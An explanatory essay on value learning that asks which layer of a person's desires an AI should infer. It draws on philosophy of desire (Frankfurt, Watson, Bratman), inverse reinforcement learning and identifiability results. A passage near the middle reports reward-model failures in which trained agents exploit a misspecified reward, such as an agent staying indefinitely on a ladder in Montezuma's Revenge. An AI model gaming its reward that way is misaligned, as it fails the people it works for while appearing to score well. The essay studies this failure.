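# Which of a person's desires should an AI treat as their real preferences?

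## Three answers to what a person really wants

Value learning is the attempt to build AI systems that infer what people want from evidence, so that nobody has to write it in by hand. The evidence can be almost anything a person does or says, such as what she buys or which answers she rates highly. On the standard picture, which *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) describes, a person reveals her values through her behaviour, and the system forms a representation of them and acts on it. This picture leaves open what the system should be trying to infer from the evidence. What people choose often differs from what they approve of on reflection, and both can differ from what they would want if they knew more.

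Suppose Ana cares for a parent and has only the late hours to herself. She watches short videos on her phone until 2 a.m. She wants to watch each next video but wishes she didn't want to. A fully informed version of her would consider that she has no other free time and advise her to watch for thirty minutes and then sleep.

Ana's desire to watch the next video is a first-order desire, a desire for something other than a desire. A system that serves it keeps showing her videos, and the better it predicts her taste, the later she goes to bed. Her desire not to want the video is a second-order desire, a desire about one of her own desires. (The philosopher Harry Frankfurt based an account of free will on this distinction.) Second-order desires can be as fleeting as any others, as when Ana feels a flash of self-disgust at 1 a.m. A stronger candidate for what an AI should serve is therefore reflective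 endorsement, a person's actual approval of a desire after thinking about it. If Ana thinks about her nights the next day and does not approve of her desire to keep watching, a system that serves her considered view locks the app at 11 p.m.

The remaining answer is what an ideal advisor would want for the person. This advisor is a hypothetical version of the person, fully informed and rational, whose wishes for the actual person determine what is good for them. Ana's advisor knows how losing sleep harms her, but also that the videos are her only leisure. A system that serves the advisor's wishes sets a half-hour limit on the videos.

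Neither the lock nor the limit is always the stricter policy. When Ana's parent settles only at 11, the lock leaves her no time for videos, while the limit still gives her thirty minutes. If she is free at nine, she can watch for two hours under the lock but only until 9:30 under the limit. Ana's disapproval is sincere and considered, but it may still rest on a mistake about what the videos do for her.

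The phrase "after thinking about it" is also somewhat vague, because it doesn't say when. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) gives the same name to a more formal notion: how far a person still supports the course that events took, judging by her preferences at a chosen time T. This concerns approval of an outcome rather than of a desire, but it makes the dependence on time explicit. Ana could judge the same night differently at 2 a.m., at breakfast and ten years later, so someone has to choose T.

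Regulators have already begun to choose between kinds of evidence, some closer to first-order desires and some closer to second-order ones. In November 2026 the European Union accused the video platform TikTok of breaching its digital rules. Chan (2026) reports in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* that officials want the company to give more weight to users' "explicit preferences" and to stop relying on viewing time when it recommends videos. Viewing time records the first-order desire the user acted on. Explicit preferences may also be first-order, since a user who taps "not interested" may simply dislike the clip. An earlier complaint, described in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), concerned features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. Help Net Security's *TikTok under EU pressure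 to change its addictive algorithm* lists screen-time breaks at night among the remedies. These resemble Ana's lock, except that users would get them whether or not they endorsed them. Both findings are preliminary, and TikTok calls the November one "fundamentally inaccurate".

### Making something good and indicating that it is good

A person's desire for something can make it good for her, or it can only be evidence that it is good for her. In the first case, the desire works like the votes in an election, where a majority makes a candidate mayor even if the voters chose foolishly. In the second, it works like a thermometer reading. The reading is evidence of a fever, but it doesn't determine whether the patient has one, and a doctor with better evidence can ignore it.

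Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, recounts that A. C. Pigou, an early welfare economist, took welfare to consist in states of consciousness and used desires, which could be measured in money, to measure those states indirectly. Later welfare economists dropped the states of consciousness and took welfare to be the satisfaction of preferences. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, points out that on a theory like theirs, a thing must be good for a person because she has the right sort of desire for it. It is not enough for her desires to coincide with her good, even without exception. Many philosophers who hold such a theory accept a full-information account, on which what a person would want if fully informed determines what is good for her.

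Heathwood describes a man who craves a slice of cherry pie, unaware that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. If desires only indicate what is good, his craving is just bad evidence. If desires make things good, a defender of actual desires can reply that the slice *is* good for him in itself, and that the harm lies in all the other desires his allergic reaction will frustrate. The same reply applies to Ana. The next video is good for her in itself because she wants it, but watching it will leave her too tired to get things she will want tomorrow. The system that keeps playing videos serves only her desire of the moment, but a system could consider only first-order desires and still not play videos until 2 a.m., provided it counted tomorrow's desires along with tonight's.

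The difference affects how an AI may use other evidence. Suppose Ana's phone also holds records of her sleep. If her desires are only evidence of what is good for her, the records are further evidence of the same thing, and enough of it could outweigh anything she wants or endorses. In principle, the system could stop consulting her. If her desires make things good for her, the records matter only insofar as they bear on what she wants, or would want if she knew what they contained, so the system must always consider her attitudes.

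Appealing to an ideal advisor does not by itself settle whether the advisor's wish indicates what is good for a person or makes it good for her. Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986), whose advisor is the model for many later ones, holds that facts about the actual person and her circumstances make a thing good for her and also explain why the advisor would want it for her. In that respect, the advisor's wish is closer to indicating what is good for her than to determining it.

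*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explicitly treats preferences as indicators of what a person wants. It argues that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences carry information about those things and can serve as proxies for them, but are the wrong target. Much other work leaves the matter unsettled. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, while 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for them, which could mean either a proxy for values or all that the researchers take values to be. Both figures are a little less reliable than they look. The reviewers drew their sample from papers citing four influential works on training models with human preferences or feedback, so it was almost certain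 to include many papers about preferences. Pairs of reviewers also agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value at all, which is not much better than chance because one answer was probably far more common than the other.

The most common of these training methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback, adjusts a model according to people's judgments of its outputs. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) observes that the method treats these judgments the same whether they come from a deep moral commitment or a passing taste. It would therefore count Ana's "more" at midnight and her "enough" at breakfast equally.

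### Three questions in one phrase

Someone who asks for Ana's "real preferences" may want to know what benefits her, what she has reason to do, or what a system may do in her name. Answering one of these questions does not by itself answer the others.

Suppose Ana has put the phone down and her parent calls out from the next room. Sleep would do her the most good, but she still has reason to get up. Sobel suggests that a person's own well-being is a significant source of her reasons but not the only one, and he notes that full-information accounts have traditionally allowed for this. Some of what a person would want with full information has nothing to do with her own good, which makes informed self-sacrifice possible. He adds that it has proved difficult to say exactly which desires do bear on her good.

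That difficulty applies to the ideal advisor. If Ana's advisor reports everything she would want Ana to do, she will tell Ana to go to her parent, and her advice will be about what Ana has reason to do. To report only what benefits Ana, the advisor first needs a way to tell which of her own wishes are about Ana's benefit. Heathwood describes how the questions of reasons and benefit are still connected. If all of a person's reasons come from her desires, and she always has some reason to do what is in her interest, then it is natural to conclude that her interest lies in getting what she desires.

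A friend may know better than Ana that she ought to be asleep, and may tell her so, without being entitled to take her phone. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on how people feel about this when the friend is an AI. The researchers gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values and used the scores to set up three AI advisors for each participant, who then read their advice on eight everyday dilemmas. The first advisor recommended the decision that the participant's values favoured and gave reasons drawn from those values. The second recommended the same decision for other reasons, and the third drew its reasons from the participant's values but recommended the opposite decision. When participants chose whom to ask, they picked the third most often (40% of selections). The researchers then described new tasks, and participants chose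 no advisor 12% of the time when deciding whom to consult and 38% of the time when deciding whom to let act on their behalf.

People's reluctance to delegate shows what they are willing to allow, but it doesn't establish that a system would wrong them by acting. The tasks were also hypothetical, and the researchers inferred each "favoured" decision from questionnaire scores without asking the participant, so some refusals may reflect a poor match. But the same three advisors were offered throughout, so they fit a participant's values equally well when she was willing to consult them and when she declined to let them act. Similarly, Ana could welcome "thirty minutes, then sleep" as advice but resent it as a setting on her phone.

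One reason to expect this gap to be widest for the ideal advisor is that the advisor is hypothetical and so cannot give a system permission. Ana can do that herself, for example by switching on the lock (whether she can then withdraw her permission at five past eleven is a harder question). But she has not agreed to something just because she *would* agree if she knew more.

### Six things an AI could align with

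In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, considers six possible targets and finds a difficulty with each. Later work often starts from this list. The last column below applies each target to Ana.

| Target | What the AI does | Difficulty that Gabriel raises | Ana's app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | Excessive literalism, as when King Midas got exactly what he asked for | Plays whatever she taps |
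| Expressed intentions | What the person means it to do | The intention may be irrational, misinformed or harmful | Takes "one more" to mean one |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows she prefers | People choose things that harm them, and learn to want less when they have little | More videos |
| Informed preferences | What she would want it to do if rational and informed | Information and instrumental rationality are compatible with any ends, harmful ones included | A half-hour limit |
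| Interests | What is objectively best for her | Her interest does not settle what she ought to do or is entitled to do | Whatever best supports her health and flourishing |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | Someone has to decide which values, and whose | Weighs her parent's needs as well |

Ana's first-order desire for the next video is a revealed preference, since she spends hours watching. Inferring preferences from behaviour is a separate problem, because many different sets of preferences would produce the same behaviour. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a later report that Gabriel co-wrote, repeats the list and describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, because a person may click on a link that neither benefits her nor reflects her values. Gabriel's worry about people who learn to want less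 applies to Ana too. She may have stopped wanting a free afternoon because she no longer expects one, and neither the lock nor the limit would give her one.

The ideal advisor is harder to place on the list. The obvious place is informed preferences, which Gabriel's abstract calls "ideal preferences", but the two labels suggest different amounts of improvement. Someone with accurate but incomplete information and ordinary human powers of thought can have an informed preference in a modest sense, while an ideal advisor has all the information and makes no mistakes in using it. Gabriel's definition covers both. The advisor could also belong in the next row, interests, because her wishes are supposed to settle what is good for Ana. But Gabriel means interests to be objective, including goods such as health, security and social relationships, and an advisor who did not care about these goods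 would not recommend them.

The table has no separate row for reflective endorsement. If Ana switches on the 11 p.m. lock, her considered view reaches the system as an instruction. If she only tells the app that she would like to stop earlier, it reaches the system as an expressed intention. If she says nothing and keeps watching, a system that measures only her viewing time misses it. Gabriel's paper uses the phrase differently, to describe principles for governing AI that people with different moral beliefs could all accept.

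The list also contains answers to more than one of the three questions. Instructions and intentions are poor guides to what benefits Ana, for the reasons Gabriel gives, yet they are the most natural source of permission to act in her name. Her interests are a better guide to what benefits her, but a less natural source of permission. Gabriel points to this gap when he says that stealing may be in a person's interest without her being entitled to steal, and it is part of why he ends up favouring principles that combine some direction by the user with objective constraints. A designer who picks a single row has therefore taken a position on what is good for Ana or on who may decide for her, and may not have noticed which. In practice, the choice tends to depend on what data is available. The app already logs every video Ana watches but has no record of what she thought of them the next morning.

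## How systems infer desires from choices

Suppose the app's log covers a hundred nights on which Ana could have gone to bed at eleven, and on eighty of them she watched videos instead. The oldest method for inferring preferences from such a record comes from economics. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to study what consumers prefer through what they buy, because economists had no good way to measure the satisfaction on which their theories of demand relied. If a shopper can afford either of two baskets and takes the first, she has revealed a preference for it. The theory of revealed preference works only if people choose rationally, so that all their choices fit one consistent ranking. Ana's choices don't appear to fit one, because she chose videos over sleep on eighty nights and sleep over videos on twenty.

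Machine learning researchers also try to infer what people want from what they do. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and a reward function specifies how much reward each action earns in each situation. This function is easy to write for chess, where a win earns 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, but much harder to write for a clean table or a good evening. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, avoids this difficulty by starting from a person's behaviour and searching for a reward function that the behaviour would maximise. It can handle choices whose consequences arrive later, as when Ana watches videos tonight and has less energy tomorrow. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the field alongside its counterpart in economics. The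 largest published application they know of is Google Maps, where engineers used 110 million trips to fit a 360-million-parameter model of how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The model improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

Reward models similarly learn from comparisons. People see two outputs, or two short clips of a system at work, and pick the one they prefer. Developers then fit a model that scores outputs so that the preferred ones tend to score higher, and reinforcement learning from human feedback uses those scores as its reward. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) notes that this can serve as an alternative to classical inverse reinforcement learning, because it also produces a reward function.

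### The rule that links values to choices

To make sense of someone who picks videos on some nights and sleep on others, a system needs a rule for how values produce choices that vary. Much of this work uses the same one. The probability that a person picks A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ))

where Δ is how much more A is worth to her than B, and β is how reliably she picks the better option. If β is zero, she might as well toss a coin. If β is large, she almost always takes the better option even when the difference is small. A negative β describes someone who tends to take the worse one.

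Ana picks videos on 80% of nights, so the odds are four to one, and βΔ must equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.386. Her choices determine only this product. If β is 1, videos are better for her by 1.386, and if β is 2, by 0.693. This particular ambiguity is harmless because doubling all of a person's values leaves their order unchanged.

Economists and computer scientists arrived at the formula separately, and Rawat and Rust show that they explain the variation differently. Economists usually assume that a person always takes the option best for her at the time, but that the observer can't see everything that makes it best. Perhaps Ana had a headache on the twenty nights when she went to bed. Some machine-learning work treats those twenty nights as mistakes. The formula is the same either way, so we can't tell from the log whether Ana ever made a mistake.

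A more serious ambiguity concerns which option she prefers. At least three accounts of Ana fit the log equally well:

| Account of Ana | β | Value of videos minus value of sleep | Bias towards videos | Chance that she watches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She prefers videos and usually picks what she prefers | 1 | +1.386 | none | 80% |
| She prefers sleep and usually picks what she doesn't prefer | −1 | −1.386 | none | 80% |
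| She prefers sleep, but a craving pulls her towards videos | 1 | −1 | +2.386 | 80% |

The app should keep playing videos if Ana prefers them and help her get to bed if she prefers sleep. Data from ten thousand more nights would make the 80% estimate more precise but would not show which of the three accounts is correct, because all three assign the same probability to every log Ana could produce.

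Changing Ana's surroundings doesn't necessarily settle which account is right either. Suppose she starts leaving her phone in the kitchen, and now watches videos on only 27% of nights. On the craving account, the craving goes away when the phone is out of reach, leaving her preference for sleep by a margin of 1, which the formula turns into 27%. But someone who thinks Ana prefers videos can reply that the nuisance of fetching the phone lowers their value to her by 2.386. Subtracting that from the videos' original lead of 1.386 also puts sleep ahead by 1. The account with a negative β fits too if Ana enjoys the walk to the kitchen. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two sufficiently different environments are enough to determine a person's rewards, up to a constant. But the proof assumes that the person chooses by the formula with no unknown bias, and the accounts disagree about whether Ana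 does.

### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this. They model a person as a reward function, which represents everything she values, and a "planner", which turns those values into behaviour and includes all of her rationality, biases and mistakes. They assume the system knows how she would behave in every situation. Even so, for any behaviour and *any* reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the same behaviour regardless. A system that picks one compatible reward function and maximises it may therefore do very badly by the person's true values. In the worst case, its shortfall is at least half the largest possible.

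Many pairs fit any behaviour, but most of them look contrived, and scientists usually prefer simpler hypotheses to contrived ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair that fits Ana contains enough information to reproduce her behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than a description of that behaviour. Some absurd pairs come very close to this minimum. In one, Ana values nothing and simply does what she does. In another, she values each action for its own sake at the moment she takes it. In a third, she hates everything she does and always picks what she hates most. Each pair needs only the description of her behaviour and a few extra lines of code.

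Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an account of Ana that her friends would accept has to be longer, because it has to state how strong each of her biases is. They mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and changed it more for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of those people would have to include such details. Armstrong and Mindermann make this part of the argument informally and present it as a conjecture. The results on simplicity also depend on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible account is the shortest.

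The argument against relying on simplicity doesn't depend on the conjecture, though. Even the most sensible account of Ana can be changed by reversing the sign of everything she values and having her planner aim for the lowest score instead of the highest. The new account predicts exactly the same behaviour and is only about two minus signs longer. So a preference for simple explanations gives a system almost no reason to believe that Ana loves her parent rather than that she hates her parent and is very bad at acting on that hatred.

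Nobody would believe the second account, and people do judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, often in agreement. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and infer that people share assumptions about what humans tend to want and what counts as roughly rational, which people cannot have learned from observing behaviour alone. They call these normative assumptions and compare their result to David Hume's point that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be. Under the theorem, a system could still learn what Ana wants, but only if a designer supplies something besides her behaviour.

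A designer could also examine how the person reaches her decisions. In an example from the paper's appendix, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money and believe, from the cards, that she has the better hand. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and believe, from his confidence, that he has the better hand. She calls in both cases, although she wants to win the hand in the first and lose it in the second. If Alice were a computer program, someone reading the code could check whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she calls when that chance is high or low. But this works only if the variable named "chance of winning" actually represents her chance of winning, and human brains have no named variables.

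### Assumptions that would settle it

The most common assumption is that β is positive and that there is no bias. A system that assumes this will infer that Ana prefers videos. The assumption works well enough when people's mistakes are random, because random mistakes average out over many choices. It fails when someone makes the same mistake night after night, because the system then counts the mistake as a strong preference. Armstrong and Mindermann consider revealed preference often acceptable as an approximation, but they similarly object that someone who fails to achieve a goal she could have achieved did not necessarily want to fail.

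A designer can instead specify what form the bias takes and estimate its size from the data. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) does this for biases in what people pay attention to, by searching for the bias settings that make the observed behaviour most likely. In principle, this recovers the biases, given enough data and an accurate model of how the behaviour arises. In Ana's case, the designer could assume that cravings vanish when the phone is in another room and that fetching it is no trouble. The designer could then use the nights with the phone in the kitchen to measure the craving, which comes out at 2.386. This interpretation depends on the assumption, because a designer who assumed the reverse would be measuring the nuisance of fetching the phone.

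Researchers can also fix one of the values in advance. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people reading serial fiction in which the researchers set the value of quitting to zero and measured everything else against it. They also describe a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers assumed that servers want to win the game, and so could infer the servers' mistaken beliefs from their serves. If the designer of Ana's app decided that sleep is better for her by 1, they could work out the size of her craving from the log. But if that starting value is wrong, the model can still reproduce her behaviour perfectly while being wrong about what she values, and its predictions may then fail when her circumstances change.

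A system that can act as well as observe has another option. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) studied simulated users who learn by experience which of several options is best but misperceive some of the results. Suppose Ana is choosing between channels and mistakes 60% of the dull videos for good ones. A channel where 50% of the videos are good seems 80% good to her, and one where 20% are good seems 68% good. She will choose exactly as a user who judges every video correctly would on an app whose channels really were 80% and 68% good. Biechy and colleagues proved that nobody who sees only the choices can tell these two users apart, however long they watch.

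Biechy and colleagues had more success with confirmation bias, where the surer a user is that she likes something, the more she discounts bad experiences with it. If the system makes an option disappoint, an unbiased user soon abandons it, while a biased user keeps coming back. In simulations, this separated the two kinds of user within 16 to 27 rounds. The researchers consider even 16 forced failures in a row far too disruptive for real people, and they would prohibit systems from fabricating outcomes. Their test also depends on assuming the right kind of bias. Forced failures can't detect the bias of a user who sometimes mistakes good results for bad ones but never the reverse.

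### People who are still finding out what they like

Ana may also have installed the app only last week. Her early choices would then reflect her guesses about what she will enjoy, and a system that took them at face value would learn those guesses rather than what she enjoys. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a film recommender whose user tries several genres before discovering that she likes thrillers best. They ask what an observer can learn about such a person from her actions, without seeing how much she enjoyed each one.

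The answer depends on how she learns. In the first model, she is a no-regret learner, which means only that her average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. Her regret is the total amount she has lost by not taking the best option every time. In the second model, she is a Boltzmann learner, who applies the choice rule given earlier (extended to more than two options) to her current estimates of what each option is worth. Those estimates get closer to the truth over time.

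With a no-regret learner, an observer can find out what she likes best. It is enough to predict, at every step, that her favourite is whatever she chose last time. Acting on these predictions costs hardly more than her own learning does: if each choice can gain or lose her at most 1, the observer's total loss exceeds hers by at most 1. (When she faces several kinds of situation, the excess is at most the number of situations.)

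Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee to learn how much a user likes the options she doesn't choose. For example, a user might watch thrillers from the first day and never try another genre. She may like all genres equally, or she may like thrillers and get nothing from the rest. She behaves identically and has no regret in either case, so any estimate of her preferences must be badly wrong in one of them, however long the observer watches. This matters when she runs out of thrillers and a recommender needs to know her second choice.

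The prospects are better for the Boltzmann learner, because she sometimes picks options she likes less, and how often she does so shows how much less she likes them. The observer counts her choices and takes logarithms, the same calculation that gave 1.386 for Ana. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that, once she has tried every option at least once, the total error of these estimates stays below a bound. If her own errors shrink reasonably fast and she keeps choosing every option often enough, the bound grows more slowly than the number of choices, so the average error shrinks towards zero. The guarantee weakens when she picks some options very rarely. They conjecture, but do not prove, results for two other measures of success with this learner, including whether the observer can identify her favourite.

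If Ana continues indefinitely as she did over the hundred nights, the Boltzmann model with β equal to 1 implies that videos are better for her than sleep by 1.386. The no-regret model implies that the two are equally good, because if one were better, she would be choosing the worse one on at least a fifth of her nights and her average regret would never shrink to zero. Neither model allows for the possibility that Ana prefers sleep. The no-regret model assumes that people end up doing what is best by their own standards, and the Boltzmann model assumes that β is positive and that the observer knows its value. The models' guarantees apply to people whose mistakes fade with experience, and Ana's nightly regret may not fade.

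### Mistaking means for ends

Even someone who makes no mistakes chooses many things for the sake of something else. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) imagine a woman who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste, her assistant should cook vegetables more often, but if she chose them for her health and dislikes the taste, it should look for healthier ice cream. Ana's twenty early nights are ambiguous in the same way. She may enjoy sleep, or she may go to bed early because she has to drive her parent to the hospital in the morning.

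Even if a person is perfectly rational, her behaviour alone does not show which of her desires are means and which are ends. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result that unlimited data on an expert's behaviour determines her reward function only up to a certain kind of adjustment. Roughly speaking, the adjustment adds reward when she arrives in a situation and subtracts the same amount, allowing for delay, when she leaves it. These changes cancel out over time, so her behaviour stays the same. A system might conclude that Ana gains reward by lying down and loses it by getting up, when all she wants is to be awake at the hospital. This mistake does no harm while her circumstances stay the same, but if they change, the added and subtracted rewards may no longer cancel out.

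Marklund and colleagues show that common reward models make a worse error, because nothing cancels the bonus. These models assume that people judge a clip by adding up how good each moment is, but people also care where the clip ends. They will prefer a clip that ends with a robot about to reach its goal, even if nothing good has happened yet. If people judge this way and the clips are one step long, the reward model learns how promising each situation is, not how good it is in itself. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of the two.

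They constructed an example with three situations to show how much damage a mixture can do. In the first, nothing happens, and an agent that tries to leave rarely succeeds. The second is an unpleasant step on the way to the goal and has a reward of −1. The third is the goal, which has a large reward but sends the agent straight back to the start. Suppose the goal's reward is 100 and the agent gets away from the start on one try in a hundred. An agent with the correct rewards keeps heading for the goal and earns about 0.97 per step on average. Now suppose the reward model gives the unpleasant step +1 instead of −1 because it leads somewhere good, an error of only 2 when the goal is worth 100. By the model's scoring, an agent that keeps going to the goal collects about 0.99 per step, while one that stays at the unpleasant step collects 1. The agent therefore stays there forever and earns −1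 per step by the true rewards, the worst possible result.

The theorem covers only this example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their exact definition of the mixture to be too strict for real systems. But they point to a real case from an earlier experiment, in which an agent was trained to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward model. The agent had to use a ladder on its way to a key, and it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues say such failures are likely when the agent can rarely reach its goal and can remain for any length of time in a promising but unrewarding situation. A system that learned from Ana's early nights to value her being in bed might meet both conditions, since hospital mornings are rare and she could lie down at any hour.

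### Which part of a choice counts as the desire

In the formula, everything that draws Ana to her phone counts as either the value of videos or a bias. The three answers to what she really wants divide it up differently. If the target is her first-order desires, the whole 1.386 is value, with no bias to correct. If the target is what she endorses on reflection, whatever part of the pull she disapproves of is bias, and the table's third row may be right. If the target is what an ideal advisor would want for her, the bias is whatever part depends on ignorance or error, such as a false belief that one more video will help her relax. Because the advisor knows that the videos are her only leisure, the bias from her craving might then be less than 2.386 but still above zero.

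All of these divisions fit the log perfectly, so the log gives no reason to choose one over another. A designer has to decide which layer of Ana's desires counts before the system can treat the log as evidence of what she wants. Setting β to 1 and leaving out the bias is also such a decision, although it looks like a technical default. Some philosophers would defend it on the ground that actual desires need no correction. Other evidence can help once the designer has decided. Researchers have run experiments that compare people's clicks with their stated wishes, and the app could ask Ana at breakfast what she thinks of the night before. But if she watched until two and says at breakfast that she wishes she hadn't, the designer still has to tell the system which of the two to count as the mistake.

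## Desires a person endorses on reflection

Many people would side with Ana at breakfast. Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) gives the best-known argument for doing so. The essay is about free will, not welfare, but its central idea carries over. People take sides among their own desires, and a desire that someone sides with is more truly her own than one she sides against.

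### Three addicts

Frankfurt calls the desire that actually moves a person to act her *will*. At 1 a.m. Ana wants both to watch another video and to sleep. She keeps watching, so the desire to watch is her will. She may also have second-order desires, which are desires about her desires, but not all of these concern her will. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them better if he knew how the craving feels. The doctor wants to want the drug but does not want to take it, and he might even make sure that he couldn't.

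If someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her, she has what Frankfurt calls a *second-order volition*. Ana has one if she wants her desire for sleep to determine what she does at eleven. Frankfurt calls a creature with no second-order volitions a *wanton*. He counts all animals and very young children as wantons, and he thinks adults act wantonly some of the time. A wanton may reason well about how to get what he wants, but he doesn't care which of his desires he acts on.

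Frankfurt describes three addicts with the same physical addiction and the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to resist it, but always fails. The wanton addict may also want both to take the drug and to refrain, but he doesn't care which desire he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his condition. According to Frankfurt, the unwilling addict can meaningfully say that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own. The willing addict can't say this, because he has made the craving his own by wanting it to move him. He may even be morally responsible for taking the drug, although he could not have stopped.

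A log of doses would look the same for all three addicts, but they would respond differently if the craving began to fade. The willing addict would try to restore it, the unwilling addict would be relieved, and the wanton would follow whichever desire was now stronger. A system that aimed to satisfy the desires a person endorses on reflection would therefore help the unwilling addict quit and help the willing addict get his drug. The wanton endorses neither desire, so the system would need some other target for him.

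Frankfurt's second-order volitions do not require much reflection. He allows that a person may be "capricious and irresponsible" in forming them and may give no serious thought to what is at stake. Ana's flash of self-disgust at 1 a.m. could include a second-order volition. Frankfurt's account explains what it is to take sides among one's desires, but not why the side a person takes should determine which desires count as their real preferences.

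### Why a desire about a desire should count for more

Watson argues in *Free Agency* (1975) that a second-order volition is itself only a desire, so to add one to a conflict is "just to increase the number of contenders". Suppose Ana wants to watch, wants to sleep, and wants to act on the desire to sleep. Nothing in this description gives the third desire any authority over the other two. She could even be a wanton about the third desire, having it without caring whether it prevails.

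Appealing to Ana's endorsement of her second-order volition starts a regress, because that endorsement would be a third-order desire, which would need backing from a fourth-order one, and so on without end. Frankfurt anticipated this and answered that a person can stop the regress by committing herself decisively to one of her first-order desires, because such a commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders at once. For example, if someone wants without reservation to be moved by the desire to concentrate on her work, she can properly say that the question of whether she wants to want that doesn't arise. Watson found this arbitrary, because if "decisive" only means that the person refuses to ask about higher-order desires, her refusal gives the desire no special relation to her.

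Frankfurt later defended the reply by comparing it to arithmetic. Someone adding up a bill could check the sum, then check the check, and never finish. She stops when she is confident of the answer, and stopping there isn't arbitrary. In the same way, a person can be *wholehearted* about a desire, with no remaining conflict about where she stands. Later still, he required only that she be satisfied with the desire, meaning roughly that nothing in her inclines her to change it. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, accepts that both moves end the regress, but argues that identification is too strong a test of being a person and satisfaction too weak. Satisfaction could also be too weak for present purposes, since someone too exhausted or resigned to want anything different is satisfied in this sense. Ana's wholeheartedness is useful to know about because it shows that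 she has made up her mind, but she may still have decided badly, just as someone confident of a sum can have it wrong.

Watson proposed dropping the hierarchy and distinguishing *valuing* from desiring. He describes a mother with a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a squash player who wants to smash his opponent's face with the racquet after losing badly. Neither sees anything in favour of the act, not even a reason that other considerations outweigh. For Watson, a person's values are roughly the aims and principles that she would say make up a good and defensible life, if she were calm and not deceiving herself. These values move her when she acts freely, but not when she acts compulsively.

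On this view, Frankfurt had the order of explanation backwards. People deciding what to do usually ask which course of action is most worth taking, rather than inspecting their desires and picking one. Their answer gives them a reason to want the matching desire to prevail. If Ana wants her desire for sleep to prevail, this is because she thinks sleep is worth more to her than another video. Her second-order volition gets its authority from that judgement.

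The requirement of a cool moment also matters because, as Watson points out, a desire can colour a person's judgement while it lasts, so that she thinks its object worthwhile only then. At 1 a.m. Ana may sincerely believe that the next video is worth staying up for, though she denied it at ten and will deny it again at breakfast. Her values need not oppose her appetites, however. Watson says that people value eating partly because they get hungry, and would feel that they had lost something if tasteless capsules replaced dinner. Ana could value her videos in the same way.

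This leaves the question of what makes Ana's values authoritative. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self* objects that Watson gives no test for whether a person's values are rational, and so only moves the regress from desires to values. Watson has part of an answer. A person can reject some of her values only from the standpoint of others she keeps, so if she rejected them all at once, she would have no standpoint left. This explains why the questioning has to stop somewhere within her values, but not why it should stop at the right ones. That gap matters more to someone who wants to know what is good for Ana than to someone who only wants to know which motives are hers.

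### Policies that last

The philosopher Michael Bratman agrees with Watson that a hierarchy of mere desires isn't enough, but he keeps the hierarchy and puts intentions at the top. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Structures of Agency*, his 2007 collection, he appeals to *self-governing policies*, which are standing intentions about how much weight to give various considerations when deciding what to do. Ana has such a policy if she has resolved to give no weight to the appeal of another video after eleven.

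Bratman argues that a person's policies represent where she stands because they connect her life over time. He draws on the tradition of John Locke, in which someone remains the same person through connections between her earlier and later states of mind. A desire can last for years without referring to the person's future. But when Ana plans at breakfast to put the phone down that night, her plan refers to her later self, and at eleven she acts on it as the plan she made earlier. If plans and policies play a large part in making her the same person over time, then she is in control when a policy controls her desires.

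This answers Watson more directly than decisive commitment does, since it names a feature that policies have and passing desires lack. It would also rule out the flash of self-disgust at 1 a.m., unless that feeling was part of something more lasting. But the reviewer doubts that the policies exclude enough. Bratman wants a policy against acting on one's desire for revenge to exclude two patterns of thought, "I want revenge, so I'll do this" and "revenge would justify this". The second doesn't mention the desire, so it isn't clear how a policy about the desire excludes it. The same problem arises for Ana, who at midnight is probably thinking that the next video looks funny, rather than "I have a craving, so I'll give in to it".

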